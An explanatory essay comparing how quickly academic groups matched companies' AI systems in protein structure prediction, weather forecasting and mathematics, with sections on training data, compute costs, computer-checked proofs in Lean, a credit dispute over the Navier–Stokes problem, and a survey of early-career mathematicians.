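Biologists and weather scientists have large, government-funded public datasets, and mathematicians publish nearly everything they prove. Public data has not been enough for academics to match companies in all three fields. In protein structure, an academic group reported matching a company's leading model about six months after it appeared. In weather forecasting, academics took between two and four years to do the same, and only for coarse maps. In mathematics, companies took a clear lead in 2026, and no university has a comparable system of its own.

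### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining one shape in the laboratory, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Since 1971 researchers have deposited these structures in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download. Its managers have estimated that reproducing an average structure would cost about $100,000. At that price, reproducing the roughly 170,000 structures available in 2020 would cost $17 billion, far more than any AI laboratory would then have paid for a training set.

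DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive and on public databases of protein sequences. The sequences help because the same protein differs slightly from species to species, and two positions in the chain that tend to change together often touch in the folded shape. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures, the model's typical error along a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, according to DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature*, so a national supercomputer could also have trained the model.

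Academics began to catch up before the AlphaFold 2 paper appeared. A group at the University of Washington used the outline DeepMind had given at a conference to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. The papers on the two models appeared on the same day in July 2021, less than eight months after the contest results. DeepMind released the code for running its model, but not the code for training it. The OpenFold project, led from Columbia University, wrote its own training code and in 2022 matched AlphaFold 2 with a model trained from scratch.

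AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test called PoseBusters, it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in 76% of cases. A conventional docking program did so in 52% of cases, even though it started from the protein's known structure. The companies did not release the code with the paper, and outsiders could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions and barred commercial use.

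Other groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 within months. In September 2024 the start-up Chai Discovery reported 77% on the same test for its model, Chai-1. In November a group at MIT released Boltz-1, with its training code and parameters free for any use, and reported accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's code to academics a few days earlier. The OpenFold group released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, having trained it on more than 300,000 experimental structures and about 13 million predicted ones. The preview came close to AlphaFold 3 on several kinds of structure but not all.

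The groups could move this fast because they had the same main dataset as the company and a paper that described the method in detail. Drug companies, however, hold many structures that they have never made public, most of them showing a protein with a candidate drug attached. Public models lack these examples. Several companies, including AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex, are now using theirs to improve OpenFold3, an academic model, by federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the parameters, not the structures. Academics will benefit from the improved model only if the companies release it.

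Isomorphic Labs may already have moved ahead again. In February 2026 it announced a drug-design system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test with small molecules and proteins unlike those in the training data. The company reported scores but did not explain the method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from private structures, more compute or a better design. Academics could eventually find a better design themselves, and a national supercomputer might supply the compute, but they could not replace the private structures without repeating the experiments.

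### Weather

The data for AI weather models comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an organisation that about 35 countries fund. Its ERA5 dataset describes the state of the whole atmosphere hour by hour for more than 80 years. Most of those values are estimates, which the Centre calculated by combining old readings from satellites, weather stations and balloons with its physics-based forecasting program. ERA5 is free to download, so anyone can train on the results of a very large calculation that a public body has already paid for.

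A typical model takes in the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then treats its own prediction as the current weather and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The University of Washington was among the first to try such models, in 2019, and in 2022 Ryan Keisler, working alone, introduced the graph network design that Google DeepMind adopted for its model GraphCast. Huawei's Pangu-Weather appeared that year. Both companies' models beat the Centre's main physics-based forecast on most measures, and in 2025 the Centre began to run its own AI system, AIFS, alongside the physics-based one.

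Companies soon had the most accurate models, but academics have greatly reduced the computing needed to train one. *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the University of Cambridge. The table shows how much each model improved on the Centre's physics-based forecast one day ahead. The last column converts the computing used in training into time on the four A100 GPUs that a typical academic has.

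| Model | Made by | Improvement | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeather, four models averaged | Inria, the French national computing institute, and partners | 5.3% | 5 days |
| Otter | University of Cambridge | 9.6% | Under 1 day |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 14.6% | 11 months |
| Otter-XL | University of Cambridge | 14.9% | 2.5 days |

GraphCast and Otter-XL have nearly the same accuracy, but GraphCast took about 130 times as much compute. Much of that difference comes from resolution. Otter-XL divides the globe into cells 1.5 degrees wide, about 170 kilometres at the equator. GraphCast's cells are 0.25 degrees wide, so it has 36 times as many. If compute rises in proportion to the number of cells, GraphCast would take only three or four times as much as Otter-XL at the same resolution. The accuracy comparison also uses the coarse grid. Diaconu and colleagues cite evidence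 that accuracy at 1.5 degrees predicts accuracy at 0.25 degrees well, but a coarse model still cannot show where inside a 170-kilometre cell a storm will hit.

Forecasters also want to know how uncertain a prediction is, so newer models produce many forecasts from the same starting point. Researchers score a set of M forecasts, X₁ to X_M, against the observed value y with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

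CRPS = average of |Xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ| over different pairs

A lower score is better. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a single forecast of 19 scores 2. Two forecasts of 18 and 20 have the same average but score 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, because the difference between them correctly indicated that the forecast was uncertain.

Training on the CRPS takes a lot of compute because the model has to make several forecasts for every example. *U-Cast*, by Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, describes a way to avoid most of this. The model first makes 100 passes through the data, learning to give a single best forecast. It then trains on the CRPS for eight more passes, making two forecasts per example by randomly switching off different parts of the network. This second stage takes 15% of the compute. A model trained on the CRPS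 from the start, with the same total compute, did 3.4% worse on a temperature test. The full version of U-Cast, which combines four models that went through the second stage separately, took about 12 days to train on one H200 GPU, or three days on four.

That version beat the Centre's set of physics-based forecasts on 93% of the combinations of variable and forecast length, by 5% on average. It did 0.2% better than Google DeepMind's GenCast, which is in effect a tie. GenCast was still better for temperatures near the ground, where its finer grid helps. U-Cast also produces odd patterns near the poles, and its forecasts become unstable after about 20 days. Its results were less than 4.5% worse for 2022 than for 2020, the main test year, even though its training data ended in 2019.

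Academics took about two years and four months to match GenCast, counting from its first preprint in December 2023 to U-Cast's in April 2026. They had come close by December 2024, when Inria's group published ArchesWeatherGen. It had the same ten-day CRPS as GenCast for geopotential height, a standard measure of pressure patterns, and was 5% worse at one day. Matching GraphCast took longer, about three and a half years until Otter-XL.

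Meanwhile, companies continued to build larger models. According to Rühling Cachay and colleagues, FGN, a newer model from Google DeepMind, took 490 TPU-days to train each of its four networks on the fine grid. Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 took 3,328 H100-days, or more than two years on four H100s. The Centre's probabilistic model needed 256 H100-days on a one-degree grid and 896 on the fine one. Forecasts detailed enough for everyday use therefore still come mostly from organisations with large computers, although one of these, the Centre, is a public body.

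When training takes little computing power, a group can also train its own model, choose the variables and regions it cares about, check how the model behaves without relying on the original developer, and test more ideas. The Cambridge and San Diego groups both found that Muon, a recent method for adjusting parameters developed for language and image models, helped a great deal. Replacing it with the usual method made U-Cast's forecasts for one to three days ahead up to 15% worse. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) describes a version of ArchesWeather that simulates the climate over decades and took a day and a half to train on four of Google's newer chips.

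Most AI weather models need the European Centre's physics-based system to estimate today's weather before they can predict tomorrow's. Aardvark, which a Cambridge-led team including Microsoft and the Centre published in *Nature* in 2025, works directly from the observations. It beat the US national forecast for many variables on a 1.5-degree grid, using about a tenth of the input data that existing systems use.

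The ERA5 record also limits how much a larger computer can help. The years 1979 to 2019 contain about 60,000 six-hour steps. At a resolution of 1.5 degrees, with the 82 changing quantities that Otter predicts for each cell, the data take up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A company can use finer maps and larger models, but it has the same 41 years of weather to train on as everyone else. As with language models trained repeatedly on a fixed text, more compute eventually helps less, and a university with a good method can come close to a company's results.

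### Mathematics

Mathematicians' main data is the published literature, and most recent papers are free to download. They also share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Until recently most mathematicians needed very little computing power, so a university had everything their research required.

Companies overtook academics within a few months. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI published ten more results in August, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported advances at Anthropic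 and Google too.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when any outside force is smooth. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks with Claude. This result implies the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed a month earlier that humans and AI would settle it around 2050.

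The largest release came on 6 October. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, or about 9%, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some solve a problem and others make progress on one. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke the argument in one and the other two relied on the same construction.

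These results took little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of thinking per result by ChatGPT Pro, a service that costs $200 a month. At that rate, 372 results took about 1,100 hours, or a month and a half of continuous use. The average excludes attempts on some 3,600 problems that produced nothing OpenAI published, but the total compute would still be small compared with that needed to train a frontier model. Academics lacked access to the model. OpenAI says it is working to release it, and until it does, no university can run the same experiment, whatever its budget.

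Companies probably lead in mathematics because they can turn compute into training data. They can use reinforcement learning on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas nobody can produce another 41 years of past weather. This is an inference, because OpenAI has published details of the model's reasoning, the compute per result and the number of problems the model tried, but not how it trained the model. But it fits the fact that firms with very different private data made similar progress in the same year.

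### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Academics can use the companies' public models, but doing so may mean sharing their ideas with a competitor. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises one such case. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, when they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the million-dollar problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on all the open ones. The system found its proof on 5 September, after 88 hours.

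Buckmaster says OpenAI knew about the pair's work before it sent its first prompt. He asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions where they had entered all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. The company offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. Live Science later reported OpenAI's more specific reply that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex in the preceding two months could have influenced the model.

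Outsiders cannot settle the question, because only OpenAI can examine its training data and records. In past disputes over who was first, mathematicians could usually compare dated drafts and letters, but here one party also ran the software in which the other wrote his drafts. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the company started a search on a huge computer after hearing only a rumour that a problem had been solved, and a professor could not have done the same in reply. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof, written with a great deal of help from AI, that infinite speeds can occur with no outside force. A professor could therefore still work at the front of the field in 2026, but he did so with a company mathematician and companies' models.

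### What a computer-checked proof leaves to referees

A referee of a mathematics paper mainly judges whether the proof is correct and whether the result is new, interesting and clearly explained. Lean can take over most of the first job. Its user writes the definitions, theorem statement and proof as code. A small program at the core of Lean then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a solution to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result their work depends on.

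Writing proofs this way used to be too slow for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses an old rule of thumb of 40 hours for a page of an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page proof would have taken 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. OpenAI's model took 17 hours. That figure is elapsed time, and many copies of a model can work at once, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the saving is still very large.

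A Lean proof establishes the intended theorem only if the formal statement expresses it correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The example code requires only natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed code, although it would reject any attempted proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because it can leave a valid proof of something other than the intended theorem.

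Reading the statement may therefore be the referee's most important remaining check on correctness. Around 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code. Readers have to check the other 400 or so without it, including the three that were withdrawn. Xena counts 290 results with code, but for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

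When the code does cover the main results, readers have much less to check. OpenAI's August release includes a file listing each main theorem and the axioms used, and noze points out that a reader has to compare 12 statements with the text instead of checking 249 pages. Some statements are much harder to read. The Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean just to state, because Mathlib lacks several of the ideas in it. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is spread over hundreds of journal articles. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

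Checking a proof by computer can also require a large machine. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the writer's machine ran out of memory processing them. Anthropic then lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Many university clusters have machines of that size, so this is more a nuisance than a barrier, but it is odd for a referee to depend on the author's computer. Lean itself can also have bugs. In August 2026 its creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of one in the core program that could have let it accept a false proof. Running a proof through an independently written checker reduces this risk.

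None of this explains why a theorem is true. Members of the Lean community have compiled and confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has about 17 million lines of code, but DeepTech reports that nobody has yet worked out the ideas in it. Buckmaster told a panel at MIT that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*). Referees can still ask for an explanation, credit to earlier work and reasons why the result matters, but with hundreds of papers arriving in a day, they will have to choose which ones deserve that attention.

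Academics gain something from the same tools. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can check their own papers and find, for example, a sign error before submission. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of putting the whole subject into Lean but warn that a rushed job would be a waste at best and would more likely do lasting damage. Their concern is practical as well as aesthetic, because a badly chosen definition becomes harder to replace with every proof that uses it.

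### Early-career mathematicians

*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) describes a survey in which three MIT researchers asked graduate students and postdocs how AI had affected them. They received 268 anonymous answers from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9% said it had risen. Permanent university posts will become harder to get according to 76%, and easier according to 7%. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

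Of the mathematicians surveyed who use AI in their research, more than half dislike doing so, yet over 60% buy a subscription with their own money. About 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, which is a lot on a student stipend. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind others who use the tools. OpenAI has also begun to offer 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but the company decides who gets a place and for how long.

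The questionnaire began in one department and spread informally, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also measured how people felt about their prospects, and some who expect to leave will stay. But nearly everyone answered before the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when hiring. A model can now produce a decent result within an hour, so it is harder to judge a mathematician by a list of publications. The change would also make young mathematicians' careers depend less on winning races against companies. But it would favour people who speak well and have access to good seminars, whereas anyone anywhere can publish a paper.

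### What the three fields show about data and compute

| Field | Data | Compute for a competitive model | Time for academics to match a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Mostly public, with more in drug companies | Within reach of a national supercomputer | About 6 months after AlphaFold 3 |
| Weather, coarse maps | Public | Days on four GPUs | 2 to 4 years |
| Mathematics | Literature public, companies' training tasks private | A frontier model | Not yet |

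Academics matched companies in protein structure and weather, where the main dataset was public and a good model needed little enough computing power for them to train. In mathematics they had nearly all the published data but still fell behind, because the best results came from very large general models. Public data therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for academics to catch up. The comparison also suggests that computing power matters less where the data is fixed and everyone has it, as with past weather, and more where a computer can generate and check new examples without limit.

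Training cost does not explain the order of the delays. Weather models cost less to train than protein models, but academics took longer to match them. Disclosure probably played a part. DeepMind explained AlphaFold 2 in detail, and the AlphaFold 3 paper described the method, although it came without the code. But Google DeepMind published GraphCast's code as well, so disclosure cannot fully explain the difference. The number of people working on the problem may matter as much, because AlphaFold 3's open rivals had obvious uses in drug discovery and attracted well-funded start-ups.

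Three fields are too few to separate the effects of data and computing power, because the fields also differ in size, commercial value and how easily researchers can measure success. Protein structure and weather forecasting have widely accepted tests, which make it easy to see when a university has caught up and may be why AI worked so well there. The comparison includes no field with private data and models that need little computing power, such as predicting illness from health records, where the results might be quite different.

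Academic and company research overlap in all three fields. Microsoft donated computing credits to the Otter project and had staff on Aardvark, the start-up Modal gave credits to U-Cast, and Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic who has academic collaborators. The length of the delay also depends on the measure. Academics have not caught up on fine-grained weather maps, and a start-up reached AlphaFold 3's score on PoseBusters before any university did. The mathematical results are only months old, so they may reflect a short period before companies release their new models. Universities could then use those models but still could not build them.
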